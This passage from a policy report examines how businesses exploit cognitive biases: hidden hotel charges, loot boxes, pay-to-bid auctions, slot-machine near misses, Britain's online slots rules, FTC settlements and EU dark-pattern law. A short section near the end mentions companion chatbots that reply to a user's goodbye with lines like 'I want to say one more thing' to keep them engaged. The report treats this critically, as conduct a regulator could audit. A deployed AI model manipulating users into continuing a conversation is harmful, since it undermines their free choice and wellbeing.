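| Guest at an honest hotel | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

For every 100 guests, the 60 naive ones overpay by $960 in total, which exactly covers the hotel's losses on the other 40.

Now an honest hotel opens, charges $100 with free extras, and advertises what its rivals charge for parking. Guests who miss the advertisement compare the old hotel's $76 with the honest hotel's $100 and choose the old hotel. A naive guest who reads it learns that she can stay at the old hotel for $86 by using her own phone and taking a taxi, so she goes back there too. The old hotel now loses $24 on her instead of making $16, and the honest hotel gains nothing by teaching her. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

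Hidden prices can persist when the share of naive customers is greater than the cost of avoiding the extra divided by its price. Here the threshold is $10/$40, or 25%. If only 20% of customers were naive, the hotel that hides the extra's price would charge $92 for a room, and a sophisticated guest would pay $102 including the $10 to avoid the extra. The honest hotel could then win her with its $100 room.

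Customers can learn, and Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer bank fees the longer they have had an account. But new customers keep arriving, existing ones forget, and companies invent new charges. Their model shows that competition can fail to remove the problem, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

Free-to-play games have a similar structure. They cost nothing to download, and players who hadn't expected to spend much may end up paying for everybody else. Unlike the hotel's extras, loot boxes may have clearly stated prices. But a player can fail to foresee her own spending just as a guest can fail to foresee a parking charge, and most of the Swiss students who set a bidding limit expected to stop at or below the value of the prize. If a rival offered a complete game for $20 and warned people about the free one, some would learn to play the free one without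 paying.

### Games that depend on a few players

Spending is much more concentrated in some mobile games than in others. University of Southern Denmark (2023) summarizes a study of 69 million players, 2,873 games and $4.7 billion of spending. The data run from August 2020 to April 2022 (University of Southern Denmark, *Mobile Game Monetization*). In some games, spending was fairly even. In the most concentrated type, the top 1% of spenders provided more than 38% of revenue. They tended to spend about $1,711 each, while an average spender paid $8.26. In a small group of games, which included every genre and age rating, the top 1% averaged $66,285 each.

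More recently, Meschik and colleagues surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19. Among the 818 who had spent money in games over the past year, the top tenth of spenders accounted for 61.4% of the total and spent about 14 times as much per person as the rest. Spending was not significantly related to family wealth. Heavy spenders were more likely than others to show signs of gaming disorder and gambling disorder.

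The Danish study used transaction data, which are more reliable than teenagers' memories, but the data don't show who the heavy spenders were or whether they could afford what they spent. The Austrian survey includes details about them, but only about 80 heavy spenders took part, and only the 103 pupils who had gambled for money answered the questions about gambling disorder. The survey also can't show whether the disorders caused the spending.

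A business isn't unfair just because a few customers do most of the spending. A few collectors probably buy most of the world's expensive wine, and they may know exactly what they are doing. In games, concentrated spending could come from a sunk-cost effect, where the people who have spent the most find it hardest to stop, but it could also come from simple enthusiasm.

Still, it changes which customers a company has to consider when it defends its product. Most players of a game with concentrated revenue spend little or nothing and may enjoy it, so surveys of the average player will be reassuring, but the company's income depends on the few who spend heavily. If many of those heavy spenders are losing control, the company has a strong financial reason to keep them playing, which is the situation Goodin warns about.

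### The case for leaving adults alone

Even someone who considers these deals unfair may not want the government to prevent them. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to stop her from harming others, and that her own good is "not a sufficient warrant". A man who spends $1,700 on a game may be a well-paid engineer with no other hobbies, and a regulator could not tell that from his account.

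He may not be making a mistake, either. Suppose a draw costs $3 and its prizes are worth $1 on average. If the suspense is worth more than $2 to him, the draw is a good purchase, just as a roller coaster ticket can be worth buying for the thrill.

The economist Robert Sugden has a more basic objection. He doubts that a biased person has a rational self inside, whose true preferences we could discover by removing the errors, though behavioural economists often write as if everyone did. A bidder who wants to stop at 50 cents when calm and to continue at 95 cents when excited may have different preferences at different times, and it is an outsider who decides that the calm ones are real.

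Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that even if true preferences exist, regulators can't know enough to act on them. They would have to know how strong each bias is, how it interacts with others, and what people already do to control it. A player might overrate rare wins but also be unusually upset by small losses, and so spend about the right amount. Correcting only one of these errors could make her choices worse.

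All marketing uses psychology. Shops charge $9.99 because it seems noticeably cheaper than $10, and supermarkets put sweets by the till. A principle that condemned all of this would be too broad to help pick out the worst cases.

These are good reasons to be careful about bans, but they don't support the sixth premise, which is about fairness. Wertheimer separated how wrong exploitation is from whether outsiders may intervene. Someone can agree with everything Mill wrote about the use of force and still think a pay-to-bid site treats its customers badly. Sugden's doubts are also a problem for sellers, because if a bidder has no settled preferences, her bid is poor evidence that the auction was good for her. Sugden would probably reply that what matters is her opportunity to bid, not whether bidding satisfies some deeper preference.

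### Restraining buyers and restraining sellers

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg defended the view, usually called soft paternalism, that the law may protect a person from her own choice only when the choice isn't voluntary enough, or temporarily to find out whether it is. Mill similarly said that one may hold back a man who is about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe.

Feinberg's view fits a newcomer who doesn't know that most bidders win nothing. It would justify telling her this and perhaps making her wait before she buys more bids. Its implications are less clear for someone who understands the odds, waits and then keeps bidding because of what she has already spent. Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree and expected more of it when the danger was greater, so an evening of bidding that costs $2,000 might need more checks than one that costs $5.

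Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people often choose means that defeat their own goals, and that teaching them about their biases doesn't reliably help. She concludes that the government may forbid some choices if the ban works, does more good than harm, and helps people get what they themselves want in the long run. She would ban cigarettes. On her view, a bidder who joined an auction to save money on a camera is a good candidate for protection. But a ban would also affect people who joined for the thrill, so the regulator would have to estimate how many bidders wanted to save money and how many wanted the thrill. Rizzo and Whitman think regulators lack this kind of knowledge.

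Many rules need neither theory, because they restrain the seller. If a rule stops a site from extending the countdown after every bid, people can still bid and still buy a camera. Mill was much less sure about freedom for sellers than for buyers. He thought society had to tolerate gambling but hesitated over whether anyone should be free to run a gambling house, and he accepted restrictions on alcohol sellers because they have an interest in promoting drunkenness.

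Sellers can fairly object that every limit on what they offer also limits what customers can buy. A bidder who loves the growing countdown would lose it. However, she would lose much less than if the government banned the auction, and the site's wish to profit from other bidders' errors deserves little weight against those bidders' own wishes. A rule may even get customers a better offer. Wertheimer noted that a seller with a monopoly may accept a reasonable price if the law rules out an exorbitant one. Similarly, a game company that couldn't sell chances to win its sword would probably sell it at a fixed price rather than not at all.

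### When a business exploits a bias

A critic still needs some way to distinguish exploiting a bias from ordinary marketing. One possible test is to wait a week and ask customers whether they would like the same offer again. The test should include the losers, since winners will endorse almost anything. Most people who lose $5 in a school raffle would probably say yes. But people also talk themselves into approving of what they have paid for. In Arkes and Blumer's study, students thought a failing project had better prospects once money had gone into it. A product therefore has a serious problem if its own customers reject it, but it may still be exploiting them even if they endorse it.

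Another test is whether the seller's profit depends on the customer's error. This explains why the cinema in the first section seems innocent. A viewer who sits through a bad film because she has paid for it earns the cinema nothing extra, whereas a bidder who stays because she has already spent $90 pays again with every bid. But the hotels in the worked example make no profit, even though each naive guest overpays by $16, so a better test is how much revenue the seller would lose if customers stopped making the error. A bookshop that sells many novels to people who will never finish them would still fail this test, although the bookseller didn't cause their optimism and can't tell which of them will give up. An auction site has more responsibility for an error that it creates, or that it knows about and could easily correct.

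Another test is whether the product would survive if its users lost the bias. Swoopo's cash auctions brought in about twice the face value of the prizes, and it seems unlikely that anyone would pay that much without making an error, except people who enjoyed the contest. Companion apps and hotels would survive, but the test is too lenient when applied to whole products, because a company can add an exploitative feature to a good product. It is more useful when applied to individual features. For example, a daily streak that unlocks nothing would have little purpose if players no longer minded losing it.

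Rough answers for some of the report's examples look like this:

| | Would customers want the same offer again? | What depends on the error? | What would happen without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | Usually | Very little | Almost nothing would change |
| Gym with annual memberships | Many who rarely went would not | Part of the revenue | Gyms would sell more single visits |
| Hotel with hidden extras | Naive guests probably would not | $40 of each naive guest's $116 | Rooms would cost $100 |
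| Pay-to-bid auction | Many losers probably would not | Up to a third of revenue and all the profit | It might survive as paid entertainment |

Loot boxes with published odds are harder to classify. Based on Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues' experiment, even buyers who could see all the odds would have offered over a third less if their beliefs had been correct. The rest of what they overpaid may have been a fair price for some suspense.

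A game company could find out more than outside researchers can about how much of players' spending is mistaken. It could show a random group of players what they had spent so far and what the next prize would cost on average, then compare their spending with everyone else's. Some might stop only because seeing the numbers spoiled their fun, so the drop could overstate how much spending was mistaken. But if the heaviest spenders cut their spending in half when they saw their own totals, the company would struggle to argue that they had simply been paying for excitement.

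## Gambling regulation: limits on design as well as published odds

Most gamblers know that the house wins in the long run, and casinos still make money from them. Gambling regulators therefore have extensive experience with products that stay profitable even when their odds are public.

In gambling policy, the closest thing to the argument from clear terms is the Reno model, a set of principles for governments, gambling companies and health services that Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer (2004) proposed in *A science-based framework for responsible gambling*. *Much Ado About Nothing?*, a review of how staff at gambling venues help customers in trouble, describes the model as largely based on individual responsibility and informed choice. On this view, adults decide for themselves whether to gamble, and other people's main job is to make sure they can decide well. The model also goes beyond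 disclosure, since it gives governments final responsibility for consumer protection laws, and *Extending the RENO Model* (Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues, 2016) presents it as a guide to reducing harm as well as informing people.

Hancock and Smith (2017), in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)*, argue that the model blames individuals for gambling harm and that governments have used it as an excuse for weak regulation. The review of venue staff found that staff mostly try to help individual gamblers who visibly lose control, with little evidence that this works. Critics want companies to have a duty of care instead. These are mainly objections to how governments and companies have used the model, and someone could accept them and still think informed choice is the right goal. Machines that can mislead a player who knows the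 odds challenge that goal more directly.

### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two sevens and a lemon on a machine that pays out for three sevens. It has no bearing on the next spin. A designer can make near misses more common without changing the odds of winning. Suppose two machines each have three reels with 40 positions, but their sevens are in different places.

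| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Sevens on each reel | 4, 4 and 4 | 8, 8 and 1 |
| Chance of three sevens | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of sevens on the first two reels only | 9 in 1,000 | 39 in 1,000 |

A notice giving the jackpot odds would be the same for both machines, although players on machine B would see this kind of near miss more than four times as often.

Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, tested near misses on 40 volunteers with a two-reel game. On each turn, either the volunteer or the computer chose one of six symbols on the left reel, and the right reel then spun. The volunteer won 50p if the same symbol stopped on the payline, which happened on one turn in six. On two turns in six it stopped one position away, which counted as a near miss. Volunteers rated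 how pleased they were with each result and how much they wanted to continue.

When volunteers had chosen the symbol themselves, near misses pleased them less than other losses but made them more eager to keep playing. Near misses did not make them more eager when the computer had chosen the symbol. In a second experiment, brain scans of 15 other people showed that near misses activated some of the same areas as winning. Clark and colleagues suggest that people respond this way because a near miss is useful feedback in games of skill. An archer who keeps just missing the target is probably improving. If the response is automatic, a player could know that a slot machine is random and still feel encouraged.

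However, players who want to continue don't always do so. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) found mixed results in earlier studies of persistence. In one of the best-known studies, a near miss came before every win, so players had good reason to take near misses as a promising sign. The paper's own experiments, with pigeons and then with people, found no evidence that near misses prolong play. There is better evidence that near misses distort players' beliefs. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, describes two studies in which players who experienced near misses reported more wins.

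### Nevada and the payline

Nevada's regulators had to decide how to handle near misses before most of this research existed. The Los Angeles Times' *A Tokyo-based slot machine distributor is under* (October 1988) reported that the regulators were reviewing 15,000 machines from Universal. A computer in these machines made jackpot symbols appear on the payline in losing combinations more often than they would by chance. The machines paid out no more often than others.

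According to the Los Angeles Times article *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*, everyone at the hearing agreed that almost all slot machines mislead players to some degree. Many, like machine B, have more winning symbols on the first two reels than on the third. A lawyer for Universal's competitor International Game Technology admitted that its machines used "subliminal inducements" above and below the payline, but said that the company hadn't "toyed with the pay line". Universal's lawyer saw this as only a difference of degree.

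The Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 to make Universal alter its slot machines, which made up nearly a tenth of the state's 122,000. Universal's programming made it impossible for players to work out the odds by counting the winning symbols on the payline over many spins. Ed Allen, who ran the regulator's electronics division, argued that a sophisticated player should be able to do this.

Allen treated the reels as a kind of odds disclosure, which Universal had made inaccurate, so someone who believes in informed choice could support the decision. It is less clear that the decision should have covered only the payline, since a player who sees three sevens just above it may feel just as encouraged. But regulators could check the payline by comparing how often each symbol appeared with its mathematical probability, and they had no similar test for whether a machine was too tempting.

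### Losses that look like wins

Modern slot machines let players bet on many lines at once, so a player can win on one line and still lose money overall. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania. A player bets $3.75 across 15 lines and gets $1.25 back. She has lost $2.50, but the machine outlines the winning symbols, chimes and counts up her "win".

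The researchers obtained the game's design documents through a freedom of information request and analysed all 259,440,000 possible outcomes.

| Lines played | Real wins | Losses disguised as wins | Ordinary losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

Someone who plays all 15 lines therefore gets the sights and sounds of a win on about a third of spins, but loses money on more than half of those spins.

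Dixon and colleagues had students who were new to slot machines play Lobstermania for two 15-minute sessions while sensors measured the sweat on their fingers, a sign of arousal. In the 40 students with usable readings, disguised losses produced about as much arousal as real wins, and both produced more than ordinary losses. But the students' heart rates slowed most after real wins, perhaps because those came with more sounds and flashing symbols. The students were playing with money the researchers had given them, so losing may have mattered less.

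The screen shows both the amount bet and the amount returned, so players could spot a loss by subtracting one from the other, but many evidently don't. Graydon, Dixon and colleagues (2017), in *Losses disguised as wins in multiline slots*, tested whether a short educational animation would help. On a game with many disguised losses, players actually won on about 10% of spins. Those who hadn't seen the animation estimated 23%, and those who had estimated 12%, according to the University of Waterloo's *Video can help you not get mugged by one-armed bandits*.

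The animation was a success for disclosure because it corrected newcomers' mistake almost completely, though the researchers had not yet tested whether it made people stop sooner. A casino would also have to get every newcomer to watch it, whereas it could change the machine's sounds for everyone at once. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) tested a sound change on a slot machine simulator in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*. When disguised losses came with a negative sound, the time players paused before the next spin was closer to their pause after ordinary losses.

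### Britain's rules for online slots

Britain regulates the design of online slots much more closely than Nevada regulated Universal's reels. The Gambling Commission (2021), which licenses gambling in Great Britain, gave companies until the end of October that year to remove several features. It said research had linked these features to more intense play, loss of control and binges. The current rules are in its *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)*. The government added stake limits in 2025.

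Most of the rules address a recognisable error or weakness.

| Rule for online slots | What it addresses | Why a notice would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2.5 seconds between the start of one game and the next, and a new press of the button each time | Continuing out of habit | Players would have little time to think about it between spins |
| No autoplay | Losing track of spending | The machine would keep betting while the player looked away |
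| No winning sounds or images when the return is no more than the stake | Mistaking a loss for a win | The sounds would contradict it |
| No "turbo" or "slam stop" button to bring the result sooner | The illusion of controlling the result | Pressing the button might still feel like a skill |
| No encouragement to chase losses or continue after deciding to stop | The sunk-cost effect and second thoughts about leaving | The player would still face the encouragement when she was trying to leave |
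| A maximum stake of £5 per game, or £2 for people under 25 | Large, rapid losses while excited or upset | A player may know exactly how much she is betting |

The last column is more convincing for some rules than for others. Autoplay lets someone spend money without making further decisions, so there may be no moment when she would use the information. The case is weaker for disguised losses, because the animation did correct players' beliefs. Even there, it makes little sense to let a company play a misleading sound and then require it to explain that the sound is misleading.

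Britain uses disclosure alongside these limits. Companies must show players their total losses or wins and how long they have been playing. Players can also set deposit limits or exclude themselves.

### The stake limits

The stake limits are the hardest of the British rules to defend as a way to correct mistakes, because a player who bets £20 on a spin knows she is betting £20. Britain's culture department, DCMS, instead defends the limits in its *Government response to consultation on proposals for the introduction of a maximum stake limit* (2024) on the grounds that unlimited stakes make it possible to lose a lot of money very quickly.

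At one spin every 2.5 seconds, a player can make 1,440 spins in an hour. With a limit of £5 per spin, she can stake at most £7,200. If the game keeps 4% of stakes, she loses £288 on average, though she could lose far more. With a £2 limit, she can stake at most £2,880 and loses about £115 on average. Online slots had no legal maximum stake before 2025. The Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance* gives the start dates as 9 April for the £5 limit and 21 May for the £2 limit.

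DCMS justified the lower limit for people aged 18 to 24 by citing their lower incomes, inexperience with money and continuing brain development, which affects how they see risk. In a survey covering the year to March 2023, 1% of 16- to 24-year-olds were problem gamblers, compared with 0.3% of all adults. The age limit is crude, since a careful 24-year-old may stake less than a reckless 26-year-old. Some respondents to the government's consultation called it discriminatory.

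The government also refused to exempt customers who can prove they can afford to lose more. About 20% of customers had staked more than £5 on a spin at least once in a year, and presumably many of them had come to no harm. This is the sort of restriction on buyers that Mill objected to, although customers can still play the same games. The limit may also do little for many people harmed by gambling, since industry data showed that even customers whom companies classed as high-risk mostly played at low stakes.

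### Whether the rules worked

In June 2023 the Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compared online slots before and after the 2021 rules. People played less intensely and didn't raise their stakes to make up for the slower games. The law firm Wiggin reports that the share of sessions over an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%. The Commission found no sign that leisure gamblers enjoyed the games less, which is evidence against the worry that design limits spoil harmless fun.

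But players were not significantly better at stopping when they had intended to. They already reported high awareness of how long they had played and how much they had won or lost, and this didn't change. The Gambling Commission couldn't tell whether problem gambling had fallen, because the main health survey had changed its methods. It also had no comparison group of players without the new rules, and the pandemic had disrupted gambling. Slots revenue continued to rise, according to the Commission, so the rules evidently hadn't made the business unprofitable.

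Almost a year after the stake limits took effect, the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compared January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025.

| Online slots | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spins per session | 136 | 124 |
| Company revenue per session, after paying winnings | £4.01 | £3.82 |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 5.9% | 4.4% |

The average session became shorter and cheaper, but the number of sessions rose by 18%, and total slots revenue rose by 12% to £773 million. Some companies had changed how they measure sessions, which makes the comparison unreliable. Revenue per active account doesn't depend on those measurements, and it rose by about 6%.

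DCMS had estimated that the limits would cut slots revenue by 5.2%. That estimate may have been right even though revenue grew, because it might have grown faster without the limits. The limits were meant to reduce the number of people who lose disastrous amounts in a night, and averages can't show whether they did. The National Centre for Social Research is carrying out a fuller evaluation, and Sutcliffe (2026) said in *Evaluation update* that the Commission planned to publish a report by the end of 2026.

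Companies had warned that strict limits would send customers to unlicensed websites, which have no limits. DCMS chose a £5 limit partly to reduce this risk. After the 2021 rules, the Gambling Commission found no evidence that customers had moved to these sites, but it also said that the illegal market is inherently hard to measure. In 2026, the law firm Harris Hagan described new survey data from the Commission in which use of illegal sites seemed low and stable overall, though some online gamblers used them. If those gamblers include many of the people who most want to place large bets, the rules may do least for the people they were meant to protect.

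### Algorithms that look for harm

Online gambling companies can see every bet a customer makes. DCMS describes algorithms that monitor all of a customer's gambling for signs of risk and can intervene without human involvement. From January to March 2026, the companies in the Commission's data contacted customers about safer gambling 5.2 million times, 32% more than a year earlier. Most of these contacts were automated, and the Commission says several companies made more automated contacts because they had refined their algorithms. Direct contacts fell by 9%.

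These figures don't show whether anybody gambled less as a result. An automated message telling a player that she has lost £300 tonight is still a disclosure, though well timed, and she may read it and keep betting. An algorithm protects her more reliably if it can stop her from betting or trigger a check on whether she can afford her losses.

A company that can predict when a customer is losing control can probably also predict when she is most likely to accept a bonus. The Commission's figures cover contacts meant to protect customers, not how often companies use machine learning to time their offers. From 1 May 2025, companies in Britain had to let customers choose which products they wanted to hear about and through which channels, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Betting and gaming horizon scanning* (2025). But a customer who agrees to receive texts about slots has not obviously agreed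 to receive them when she is most likely to give in.

### What could carry over to AI products

The British rule on leaving a game would need little change to work for companion apps. The Commission says companies should not encourage customers who have chosen to exit a game to keep playing, for example by offering a free game. A companion app that answers a goodbye with "I want to say one more thing" does something very similar. A regulator could forbid such replies unless the user had asked for them, and test for them with an audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues. A chatbot's replies vary more than a slot machine's sounds, so the regulator would have to set an acceptable failure rate and repeat the test after updates.

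British rules forbid slot machines from celebrating losses with sounds that give a false impression of the result, even though the machines show the player's stake and return. The ban also suggests that an AI label shouldn't excuse a chatbot character that claims to be real.

Loot boxes and pay-to-bid auctions are closer to slot machines because users pay for each attempt. A regulator could set a minimum time between purchases or a maximum price per draw, then measure how spending changed.

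Much of the British system has no equivalent for companion apps. The government introduced the stake limits by adding a condition to every online casino's licence, but a company can generally launch a companion app without such a licence. A subscriber who pays $20 a month has no stake to limit, and she may lose sleep or time with friends instead. A regulator can add up gambling losses in pounds, but an extra hour with a companion app might be a comfort to one user and a problem for another.

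Companion apps could still look for signs of harm, but they would have to analyse private conversations instead of bets. Users might reasonably object to that, especially if the company could use the same analysis to make its characters harder to leave.

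## Consumer law: when agreement does not count

Consumer law covers any company that sells to the public, including companion apps, game publishers and auction sites that have no gambling licence. It relies heavily on disclosure. A seller who states the price and the main features honestly can usually keep the money, even if the purchase was foolish. But American and European lawmakers have also written rules under which a seller's conduct can be unlawful even if the customer agreed to it.

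### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Disclosure can often fix this. For example, advertising a game as "free" is much less misleading if the same line also states that the game sells loot boxes.

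The disclosure has to reach people, though. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com*, a group of companies had mailed out cheques for about $3.50, with fine print saying that anyone who cashed one was agreeing to pay a monthly fee for internet access. About 225,000 people and small businesses were billed, and fewer than 1% of them ever logged on. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled against the companies, even though they had a signature on every cashed cheque. It held that a mailing can mislead people through the overall impression it creates, even if it also contains a truthful disclosure.

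Unfairness is a separate charge, and the FTC can bring it even if the company hid nothing. Under a definition Congress adopted in 1994, the agency has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that customers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to customers or competition don't outweigh it. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said it would normally leave people to make their own choices, but would step in when a seller "takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking".

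A cognitive bias could be such an obstacle, but courts usually consider an injury avoidable if customers had reason to expect it and a way to escape it. In *Davis v. HSBC* (2012), a man complained that advertisements for a store credit card hadn't mentioned its annual fee. The court dismissed his claim of unfairness because he could have cancelled the card within 90 days without paying the fee. A well-run auction site gives its bidders both the information and a way out, so they would generally lose the same argument.

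### A disclosed dollar auction under the three-part test

Suppose an American website auctions $10 bills under the rules of the dollar auction, states the rules clearly and makes everyone pass a quiz on them. If its customers bid like the Swiss students who knew the rules, and we treat one franc as one dollar, the winner loses $4.64 on average and the runner-up loses $13.89. Together they lose $18.53 per auction, or $185,300 over 10,000 auctions. The FTC's policy statement treats a small harm to a large number of people as substantial, so the auctions probably meet the first part of the test.

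It is much harder to argue that bidders could not avoid the injury. The company will say that nobody had to bid and that anyone could have stopped at $9. The FTC could reply that people can avoid an injury only if they have reason to expect it, and that bidders like the Swiss students are bad at predicting how much they will bid. It could add that the company made it harder to stop by charging the runner-up and forbidding bidders to agree on a truce. But the company disclosed both rules, and courts have been reluctant to find that a customer's own poor self-control made an injury unavoidable. The company would probably win on this point with adult bidders, unless it had goaded them during the auction.

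The company has a weaker case on the third part, the weighing of benefits. Some bidders enjoy the contest and a few get a bargain, but the bargains come out of other bidders' losses and are already included in the $18.53. The company could also reduce the injury at little cost by showing bidders earlier results. Among the Swiss students, combined losses were about 80% smaller in the groups that had seen such results, though the effect was weaker online. An auctioneer that has these figures would struggle to show that withholding them benefits anyone else.

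This last argument supports more disclosure. If the site published its results and people kept bidding, the FTC would have few legal arguments left. The agency also used disclosure itself in 2011, when it issued a notice warning consumers that pay-to-bid auctions resemble lotteries more than ordinary auctions.

### Three FTC settlements

The FTC's recent cases about games and subscriptions go further than its general tests might suggest.

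In December 2022 the FTC announced that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, would pay $245 million in refunds, on top of a $275 million penalty over children's privacy. According to the FTC's complaint, a single button press could buy an item, and the button layout was so inconsistent that players bought things while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or look at an item. Epic also let children buy in-game currency without a parent's consent until 2018, and it locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. A clearer price would not have resolved the complaint, which was about how the purchases happened.

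In January 2025, HoYoverse, the publisher of Genshin Impact, agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC allegations that it had misled players about their chances of winning rare prizes and unlawfully collected children's personal data. The FTC also objected to making players convert money through several layers of virtual currency, which made it hard to see what a prize cost. Under the settlement, the company must publish its odds and exchange rates, let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, and get a parent's consent before selling loot boxes to anyone under 16.

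Amazon agreed to a far larger settlement in September 2025, with a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to customers of Prime, its subscription service. The FTC had accused it of enrolling people without their consent and deliberately making it hard to cancel. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", and it involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, according to the complaint. The company must now provide a clear button for declining Prime, and may no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping."

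| Case | What customers were not told clearly | What was wrong with the design |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Games | That a button press would charge them | Confusing buttons, and locked accounts for people who disputed charges |
| HoYoverse | Their real chances of winning rare prizes | Layers of virtual currency, and sales of loot boxes to children |
| Amazon Prime | The terms, before they gave their billing details | Offers that were hard to refuse and a long route to cancellation |

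Design played a part in all three cases, but the FTC could argue that Epic's and Amazon's customers had never really agreed to some of the charges, and that HoYoverse's players had agreed on the basis of bad information. None of the cases was about adults who understood an offer, accepted it and overspent because of a bias. The restriction on HoYoverse's sales to under-16s comes closest, because it requires a parent's consent no matter how clearly the company publishes the odds.

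Settlements also make weak precedents, because no court has to decide whether the agency's theory was right. Shortly before the Amazon settlement, a judge did rule on disclosure, finding that the company had broken the law by collecting billing details before it disclosed the terms. The law the FTC relied on, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, separately requires sellers of such subscriptions to provide a simple way to stop the charges, and a company can't meet that requirement by disclosing that cancellation is difficult.

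### California's rule on consent

California's privacy law, which voters strengthened in 2020, defines consent so that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". If a company needs a person's consent to use her data and uses a dark pattern to get her to click "I agree", it doesn't have her consent. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the state has tried to bring consent in the institutional sense closer to real authorization.

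California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Under the state's regulations, the designer's intention is relevant but not decisive, so regulators don't have to establish the designer's aims, which matter to Noggle and Klenk. The regulations also say the more private option must not take longer or be harder to choose than the less private one, which regulators can check by counting steps. In March 2025 Honda agreed to pay $632,500 to California's privacy agency in a case partly about a cookie menu that required two steps to refuse advertising cookies and one to accept them.

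The rule covers only personal data, so somebody who buys 150 bids or a loot box can't use it to get her money back. The company may still need valid consent for some of what it does with the records of her play. Colorado and Connecticut have similar clauses in their privacy laws.

### How much the design of an offer matters

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested how much dark patterns change what people agree to. They offered American adults a data protection plan of doubtful value that was free at first and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month. Participants believed they were really signing up.

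The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". People who chose the second went through further screens, where they had to say that they did not want to protect their data in order to refuse. People in the aggressive version who kept refusing also had to sit through several pages about identity theft, each with a countdown, and then answer a confusingly worded question.

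| Version | People who finished | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 644 | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 600 | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 518 | 41.9% |

Another 65 people gave up partway through the aggressive version. Counting all of them as refusals lowers its acceptance rate to 37.2%, still more than three times the rate for the plain offer.

If the three groups were otherwise alike, more than half of those who accepted the mild version would have declined a plain offer. Price made no significant difference to how many people accepted, which is odd for a voluntary purchase and suggests that many of them weren't weighing the plan against its cost. Aggressive tactics made people angry but mild ones didn't. Similarly, users in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments reacted badly to coercive restraint but tolerated the fear-of-missing-out hook. Less educated people were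 more susceptible to the mild version.

A second experiment tested the tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages urging people to act immediately did not increase sales. Better disclosure could address hidden information and perhaps trick questions. It would do little about obstruction, because a person who has to click through five screens to say no already knows she wants to say no.

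These results support California's rule for the worst designs, but they don't make it obvious where regulators should draw the line. The mild version used only techniques that ordinary online businesses would readily use. A rule that invalidated every agreement obtained with a "recommended" label would affect a large share of online commerce.

### Europe's average consumer

European consumer law rests on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under its general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. The courts describe this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This standard helps sellers, who can argue that such a consumer would have noticed the terms and done the arithmetic.

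In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether the "average consumer" in EU law has cognitive biases. The case (C-646/22) concerned Compass Banca, an Italian bank that offered personal loans together with insurance, some of it unconnected with the loan. Italy's competition authority thought the presentation could make customers believe they wouldn't get the loan without the insurance. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two contracts, and it fined the bank €4.7 million.

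The court kept the old standard but held that it allows for the possibility that constraints such as cognitive biases impair a person's capacity to decide. It also held that presenting a loan and insurance together isn't automatically aggressive or unfair, so authorities have to look at the circumstances. If they find a practice unfair, they may require a reflection period between the contracts, unless a measure that interferes less with the business would work equally well.

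After this ruling, a company can't defeat a claim just by saying that a circumspect person would have stopped bidding. A regulator could answer with evidence of a sunk-cost effect, such as Augenblick's study of Swoopo. It would still have to show that the site fell below professional standards and that the bias was likely to distort what an ordinary, sensible customer did. The delay that the court allowed as a remedy is relevant to sunk costs because it gives a bidder an evening away from the countdown, which a notice can't do.

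### Platforms and AI systems

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, bars platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It has no exception for platforms that disclose how their interfaces do this. The European Commission relied on Article 25 in December 2025 when it fined the social network X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy a blue checkmark that users took as proof of identity.

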